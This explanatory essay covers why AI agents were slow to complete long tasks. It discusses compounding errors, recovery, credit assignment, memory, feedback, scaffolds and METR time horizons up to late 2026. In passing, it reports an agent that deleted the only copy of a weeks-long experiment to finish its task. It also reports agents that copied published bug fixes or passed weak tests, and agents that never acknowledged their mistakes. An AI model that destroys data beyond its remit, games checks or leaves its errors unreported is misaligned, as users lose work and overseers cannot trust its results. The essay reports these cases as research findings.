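Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models can carry out a long plan they are given. Each model got a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This gave the model both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), so the task tested only execution.

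Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Its accuracy must have fallen along the way, because it started close to perfect, and a constant accuracy would have to be as low as 95.5% per turn to produce that result.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' records of their own earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though this loss nearly disappeared in the largest models. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from pretraining, because a model trained to continue text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes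 with another mistake. The vending agent that kept writing about a tool without calling it may be a similar case.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned first were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. A simpler explanation is that they worked out each turn from scratch, because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason, which supports this explanation.

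Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. With a required accuracy of 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps. Yet GPT-5 failed a fifth of software tasks that take a person 25 minutes, and few such tasks can involve thousands of steps. Mistakes in carrying out simple steps therefore probably explain little of its failure on real work.

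Even with reasoning, however, a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small sums in which each step used the result of the last. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A follow-up traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

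### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the no-repair formula to argue that language models were "doomed". These models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun assumed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as (1 − *e*)^*n*, "assuming independence of errors". With an error rate of 0.1% per token, that chance halves about every 700 tokens.

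The forum essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* explains why the problem looked so hard to fix. Halving the error rate would be an outstanding achievement, but it would only double the length of a coherent answer. Teaching models to correct themselves seemed to require a dataset many times larger than the internet, made up of the models' mistakes, each followed by a human-written correction.

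The algebra is right, but Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The uniform error rate is doubtful too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context. Most of the rest, such as the second half of a common phrase, are hard to get wrong. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. Arbuzov and colleagues built this model from other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. It still predicts that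 accuracy will decline if the number of risky tokens keeps growing.

Recovery is a stronger objection to LeCun's argument, which in its strong form implies that any error rate above zero makes long outputs almost certain to fail. The agent that was on track 91% of the time is a counterexample, because it made errors at every task length and its chance of success still levelled off. A model can leave the set of correct answers and return to it, as it does when it writes "wait, that's wrong" and redoes a calculation. The lack of a collection of corrections also turned out to matter less than it had seemed, because reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own mistakes without a person writing out each correction.

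Agents that complete week-long software tasks are further evidence. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, LeCun's formula gives a 10,000-token output about one chance in 22,000 of being correct, and these agents write far more than that. Either harmful errors are extremely rare or the agents repair many of them. LeCun's argument still holds in a weaker form, since errors add up when nobody repairs them. How much this limits agents depends on how often they notice and fix their mistakes.

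### Where agents break, and whether they notice

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, added subtasks to tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot to see where agents failed. Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and later with operating systems and databases.

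Under the no-repair formula, success falls fastest at the beginning, so the formula can't produce a slow decline followed by a sharp drop. Something must make later subtasks riskier. The researchers attribute many of the failures to bad plans and forgetting. In one case, an agent set a filter for new products only, then put a refurbished product in the basket after a long search, although the instruction was still in its context window. The models tested were GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and stronger models probably reach the sharp drop later. But these results are a reason to be careful with Ord's suggestion that the risk falls as a task goes on.

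The most detailed study of recovery is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). People read 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, and marked the first step where each run went wrong. After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged the mistake.

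Errors were far from independent. In software tasks, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% wrong after an incorrect one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this may reflect hard stretches of a task, where any agent would make several mistakes, but many later errors resulted directly from earlier ones. Invalid commands, for instance, often resulted from a false belief the agent had formed several steps before.

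When agents noticed a mistake, they had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Agents therefore seem much better at dealing with errors that cause a visible failure. Omissions usually don't cause one, since a program that skips a backup may run perfectly well. Rahman and colleagues could count only what the agents wrote down, so they may have missed cases where an agent noticed a mistake and changed course without saying so.

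This also explains an odd contrast between software agents and computer-use agents. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests exposed the errors. With a 3% error rate per step and no repairs, they would have completed an average run of 28 steps only about 43% of the time. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19% of their tasks. Noticing a mistake helped little when they had no good way to check a fix. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so feedback may not account for the whole gap.

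An agent can respond badly even to an error message, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it closed its vending business. Tests of recovery may also overstate agents' ability by focusing on errors that the environment reports. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survival game for evaluating agents, counts it as recovery when an agent moves its house after the game rejects the site, or fetches materials after the game reports a shortage. An agent could do well on both and still miss a mistake that produced no message.

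Asking another model to find the mistake is not yet a dependable solution. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best result was finding 27% of first mistakes in software and 32% in computer use, though the test was strict and gave no credit for picking the step next to the right one. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find mistakes, and it did better than the leading models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, success rose from 82% to 90%. So the weakness seems to come at least partly from a lack of training, as it did in the button game.

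An agent that recognises its mistake may still have to work with the damage it caused. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents return to an earlier point in a job, with their files restored and a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, they compared this with carrying on from the damaged state and with starting over. Agents that carried on stopped making progress earliest, and agents that could go back solved the most tasks.

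Going back to an earlier state restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and only if the software kept copies. It can't recall an email or reverse a payment. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' study ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished its task. The benchmark scored the run as a success, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run.

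## Missing practice, memory and feedback as explanations of the lag

Uncorrected errors explain why a small weakness can ruin a long task, but not why models had the weakness in 2023 or why it shrank so quickly in 2025 and 2026. Researchers usually blame one of four things: no practice at long tasks, no lasting memory of what was learned on the job, little feedback on whether the work was good, or scaffolds too poor to draw out what the models could do. Lack of practice and lack of feedback best explain when the gains came and why they came first in software. Lack of memory better explains what agents still did badly in late 2026. Poor scaffolds probably mattered least.

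### Practice with one score at the end

Companies trained the first chatbots mostly on single replies, so the models had hardly any practice at working on a task for hours. If this was the main cause of the lag, agency should have improved soon after companies applied reinforcement learning to longer tasks, starting with fields where a program can check the result.

Such practice is inefficient, as Karpathy explained to Patel in October 2025. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes everything in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

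In a common version, the software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and uses the difference to make every token in that attempt more or less likely. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average here is 0.03, so every token in a successful attempt gets +0.97 and every token in a failed one gets −0.03. If a successful attempt spends forty steps on a bad idea before finding the answer, the tokens in those forty steps also get +0.97. Bad ideas should turn up more often in failed attempts, so the model does eventually learn to avoid them, but it may need a great many attempts. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, meaning how to tell which of many decisions deserves credit for a result.

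Long tasks make the problem worse. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.2 bits if the model passes 3% of the time. At the same pass rate, a software project of 2,000 steps yields no more information than a maths solution of 20 steps. If all hundred attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The score also takes longer to arrive. Patel (2025) pointed out that a model may have to do two hours' worth of computer work before anyone can see whether it succeeded.

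One remedy is to have people mark every step. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study of maths solutions in which this worked much better than marking only the answer, but it took 800,000 human labels. Other methods assign credit to individual steps with less human work. *VICT* (2026) describes some that compare what a model did in the same situation on different attempts, and others that start several continuations from one point. If ten attempts continue from the same half-finished program, and the ones that run the tests first usually succeed, running the tests deserves some credit.

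*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead estimates the value of each step after the outcome is known. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes whole-task and step-by-step credit, and relies more on step-by-step credit where the model gave its own action a low probability. That method beat the alternatives it was compared with, but only on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. The leading companies publish little about their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much these ideas contributed to the gains.

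Coding and mathematics suit this kind of training because a program can run tests or compare an answer within seconds. Companies can run enormous numbers of attempts and choose problems easy enough that some attempts succeed. Even so, OpenAI took about 18 months after GPT-4 to release o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Patel thought that if such a simple-sounding idea took that long, computer use would be much harder, because it involves images, longer attempts and far less training data.

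The timing of the gains fits the practice explanation. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came after pretraining. Horizons also began to double faster as companies expanded reinforcement learning. But computing budgets and pretrained models were growing at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that practice caused the gains.

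The companies have behaved as if practice matters. Patel's later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes a supply chain of firms building environments in which AI models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He found this revealing because people can learn a program when they start a job, without training in advance on every program they might one day use.

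### Memory that does not last

In his June essay, Patel reported spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs. It bothered him more that they didn't improve, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked.

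Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel concluded that even if companies collected more training data, models could not replace most office workers until they could learn on the job.

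Karpathy gave a similar diagnosis, describing what a model learned in pretraining as "a hazy recollection" and the text in its context window as more like working memory. Patel calculated that one version of Llama 3 holds about 35 million times as much information per token of context as per token of pretraining text. But that working memory is lost when the session ends. Karpathy suggested that sleep moves some of the day's experience into people's long-term memory, and said language models have no such step.

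*Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that adjusting a model's parameters after each day's work usually makes the model forget other things, or changes very little because a day's work supplies so little useful data. It proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation instead. If a worker takes in 40,000 tokens a day, a context window of a million tokens holds 25 days, which is enough for many projects but not for a career.

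Summaries extend this further but lose details. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had made together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Stored notes also go out of date. *The Horizon Gap* describes a test in which later information revised earlier facts, and seven systems with various kinds of memory averaged only 27.9%.

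If lack of memory caused the lag, agents should gain little from repeating similar work, and better memory should make them much more capable. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents gain from such repetition. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, which the agent has to discover. An agent that remembers this should need fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database's owner renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

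To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. A system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained only 8.6% and cost more to run than any other. Agents also tended to keep early mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong, so remembering more would not have been enough.

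*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tested newer models on more realistic work. Professionals in fields such as finance, law and healthcare wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

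These figures are weaker evidence about learning than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent that passed three-quarters of the levels it reached, and learned nothing between them, would clear about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the tasks. The results are close to what we would expect from a capable agent that learned nothing. They don't rule out learning, because later levels may be harder and learning may have offset the added difficulty.

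Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, but doubted that the lack of it was the main obstacle for most work. In software, agents could not yet match a person given three hours, and he thought they usually failed because they were bad agents or confused. Later gains support his view, since by November 2026 agents could complete software tasks that take a person a week, without any general solution to the problem Patel described. AutoGPT's failures in 2023 don't fit the memory explanation well either, since it downloaded the same article twice within a few steps.

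Lack of memory matters more in jobs that never finish. The café agent Mona lost track of its old orders, and a longer context would only have delayed this. Researchers are still working on a more lasting solution. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a way for models to retain new knowledge, roughly the step Karpathy said was missing. Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

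### Feedback that is slow or hard to judge

An agent needs feedback during training because reinforcement learning requires something to score its attempts. It also needs feedback during the job, to know whether to redo a step. Software provides both, and many of the software agents whose mistakes Rahman and colleagues studied recovered because tests failed. If feedback is the main constraint, progress should be slow wherever success is hard to judge, even on short tasks.

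Patel's podcast jobs were short tasks of this kind. No test can check whether a clip will interest his audience, and he might not have been able to explain what makes one good. He blamed the models' memory, but a lack of feedback would have produced the same mediocre clips. Greenblatt thought that ordinary fine-tuning on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would solve these jobs, and that companies hadn't made this into an easy-to-use product. If Greenblatt is right, a few hundred of Patel's judgments of their work would have helped the models more than a new kind of memory.

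Greenblatt also questioned how much human learning differs from model training. He guessed that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. He argued that people do this better because they learn more from each experience and judge their own work more reliably. A model that trains on its own judgements will learn to exploit their flaws. If it overrates confident writing, for example, it will learn to write confidently.

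Some direct evidence suggests that models judge their own work poorly. *The Horizon Gap* reports that asking a model to correct its reasoning without outside information does not reliably help and can make the answers worse. In a 2025 comparison, GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. Presumably the better model's remaining errors were harder to see. These were old models, and later ones may do better.

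Even in software, feedback can mislead. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let agents use the web while fixing known bugs. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published repair, so Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off web access. Training based only on test results would have rewarded this copying. *The Horizon Gap* also reports that an inspection of SWE-bench, the original set of software bugs, found many accepted repairs that had passed weak tests or copied a solution from the bug report. Removing these cut one leading system's score from 12.5% to 4.0%.

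Outside software, *Continual Learning Exam* tested the value of feedback by telling agents which requirements they had missed and allowing one more submission. The median gain was only 5.3 percentage points. Part of that may come from having a second attempt, and part from reaching later levels that the agent would otherwise not have seen. This result is evidence against a strong version of the feedback explanation, which holds that agents would do professional work well if someone told them what was wrong. It provides little evidence about training, where a model could receive such comments on millions of attempts.

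### Better scaffolds compared with better training

A more optimistic view in 2023 was that GPT-4 already had the ability to act as an agent and only needed better software around it, often called a scaffold or harness. If so, a good scaffold should turn an old model into a good agent. Researchers can test this by changing the scaffold while keeping the model, or the reverse.

The earliest comparison is still one of the most useful because it includes a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained. METR (2024) tested this version and later GPT-4 releases on 195 fairly easy tasks. With the same basic scaffold, success rose from 5% for the pretrained model to 30% for the June 2023 release. METR then added better tools, improved the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised success to 38%, but the increase was not statistically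 significant. AutoGPT did worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so bad software did hold some agents back.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and question-answering and reasoning tasks carried about 60% of the weight in the test. OpenAI's training had also taught the model to follow instructions in general, so the rise to 30% doesn't isolate the effect of practice at long tasks.

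Later comparisons mostly gave similar results. METR (2026) tested in February whether Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, gave longer horizons than the general-purpose scaffolds METR normally uses. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer horizon in 50.7% of the resampled results, about what chance would give, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

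Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that earlier studies had lacked. On 45 hard software bugs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as repeating the run with nothing changed. The choice of model mattered far more. Across the three scaffolds, a small Qwen model fixed 10 to 15 of the bugs and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36 to 38. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model fixed, the releases together brought no significant improvement but nearly doubled token use.

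Scaffolds affected older models more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's published scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Even with its best scaffold, GPT-4o scored far below the newer models with their worst.

Some experiments found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a small coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a simple scaffold and 61.7% in a specialised one, and most of the gain came on tasks with many steps. Faulty connections between scaffold and benchmark may account for part of these gaps. In one study that Liu and Han describe,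 a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Results also depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that Claude beat GPT on command-line tasks in one scaffold and lost in three others, once by 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports similar reversals, but *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found none on long AI research tasks, where the scaffold mainly affected how consistent a model was from run to run. The evidence that scaffolds have small effects comes largely from software repair, so they may matter more on other tasks.

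*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for scaffolds. It divides each job among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a record of the task and assigns the next piece of work. An executor does that work in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the files and programs but not change them, checks what the executor actually did, and the manager marks nothing as finished without the auditor's evidence. This setup raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench.

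Newer models brought a similar gain on WeaveBench without a new scaffold. In OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, success rose from 1.8% with GPT-5.1-codex to 33.3% with GPT-5.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on long tasks, since the newer model may also have had more or better pretraining.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treats the training that follows pretraining as drawing out abilities the model already has. Part of the optimistic view could be defended on this basis, since GPT-4 may have had some hidden agency, most of which companies needed further training to bring out.

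### How the explanations fit together

| Explanation | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of practice | Agency improves soon after training on longer tasks, first where programs can mark them | Horizons doubled faster as reinforcement learning expanded, and software led |
| Lack of lasting memory | Agents learn little on the job and can't do long tasks until this changes | Agents still learned little, but could do week-long software tasks anyway |
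| Lack of feedback | Progress is slow where success is hard to judge, even on short tasks | Software and mathematics were ahead, but comments and one retry helped little elsewhere |
| Weak scaffolds | Better software turns old models into good agents | A few large gains, but usually smaller than those from newer models |

Practice and feedback are nearly the same explanation, because a model can't practise by reinforcement learning unless something scores its attempts. Scaffolds overlap with the other explanations too. In Ma and colleagues' scaffold, a manager supplies memory and an auditor supplies feedback, so their result supports the memory and feedback explanations at least as much as the idea that GPT-4 was a capable agent all along.

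Practice and memory can partly replace each other. A model that has rehearsed Excel thousands of times doesn't need to learn it at work, and one that learned quickly at work wouldn't need the rehearsals. But they lead to different forecasts. If companies have to build practice environments for each kind of work, agency should keep spreading unevenly, with shops and cafés some way behind software. If a company finds a way for models to learn on the job, many fields could catch up at once, because copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learn, as Patel pointed out.

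## How far agency had caught up by late 2026

By November 2026, the best agents could finish about half of the self-contained software tasks that take an expert a working week. Inside OpenAI, agents finished slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour research jobs that staff gave them. The gap between agents' knowledge and their agency looks nearly closed if the first figure is the better guide to what they can do, and still large if the second is.

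### How METR turns human hours into a score

METR starts by timing professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the agents and are asked to finish each task as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

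An agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for attempts that passed by cheating and correct the marks. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here p(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which means that each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. A higher β makes success fall faster. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

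*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, this comes to *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5's horizons of about 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time. It also gives a 99% horizon of around half a minute, but that number is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

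### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

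The doubling time of about seven months is a long-run average, and recent doubling times are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from METR's November 2026 update.

The later figures are also the least certain. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, and the best models usually failed very few of them. METR's November update added much longer tasks, so the working-week figure doesn't depend on the old set alone. But few people will spend a week on a test task, and if METR had to estimate how long most of the new tasks take people, those estimates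 will be less accurate than the old times.

### Errors in the human times and in the curve

Two competent programmers can take very different amounts of time to do the same job. METR calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. A task is more likely to have one of the longest recorded times if the people who attempted it happened to be slow, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest, which would make models that solve them look more capable than they are.

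METR tried to estimate how errors in the task lengths affected the horizons by adding more random errors and projecting the resulting trend back to zero error. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction was plausible. The 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% higher. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

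These corrections make little difference to the history of the lag. A 30% reduction equals about half a doubling, or less than two months of progress at the November pace, and a 60% reduction equals less than five months.

METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from almost 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did very well on a few public problems in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

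The shape of the fitted curve can also produce odd results. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect from a better model.

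Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises again. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on every measure they used.

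This mostly affects models from GPT-4's era, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. GPT-4 was nearly as good at 15-minute tasks as at four-minute ones, so its four-minute horizon suggests a sharper limit than it had. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, could lie beyond the tasks METR had then. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, agents could go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon without improving much.

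Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress in software ability even if the hours on its axis are somewhat wrong. The hours have much less meaning outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos and across a broad range of paid work.

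### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies can see how agents perform on real work rather than tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

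Many of the agents' longer successes also depended on people. OpenAI's September report found that staff had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the unclear cases. The results also cover only jobs that researchers thought worth delegating, so they provide little evidence of how agents would do on other work.

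By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day. Staff had also begun to ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This heavy use is poor evidence of autonomy, because an agent can be useful without working alone.

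Google DeepMind's figures are similar. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A change counts towards the 88% whether a person rewrote half of it or corrected one instruction, so the figure doesn't measure how much work was left to people.

Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

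Grading explains part of the difference from METR's results. METR's programs check whether software passes its tests, whereas a colleague also cares whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR has found that agents' success drops substantially when a person judges the work as a whole.

### Naam's case against the benchmark

Ramez Naam used the companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He derived METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for comparable models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *AI 2027* projected horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

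Naam's converted horizon for the best models available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% success on jobs of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

One of the three objections Naam records to his own argument is that the index may not be the best measure to start from. The 26.7 hours does look too high. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so even a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests only about seven to ten hours at 80%. That estimate narrows the gap, but it is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

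Another is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, for example because a file was missing or the request was based on a mistake. Suppose that an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon on tasks that can be done, and that 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. By METR's formula, the impossible tasks would make its 80% horizon five times shorter, but its 50% horizon only about a third shorter. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no task would be short enough for the agent to reach 80%. Outsiders don't know what share of the companies' tasks were impossible, but METR's tasks have known solutions, so the problem affects only the companies' side of Naam's comparison.

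The gap is smaller at 50% success. If OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, their 50% horizon on this work was probably between two and three hours. METR's figure of about 40 hours is 13 to 20 times as long. Some of that difference may also arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher who knows the code could finish the same job much faster. If newcomers took three times as long, a 15-fold gap would shrink to fivefold.

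The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to three times. This is weak evidence about horizons in everyday work, since a company's models can improve quickly while its staff still have to steer them. Anthropic also removed evidence from the public version on the grounds that it could help competitors, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam reasonably complains that outsiders can't make the comparison for Anthropic that they can make for OpenAI.

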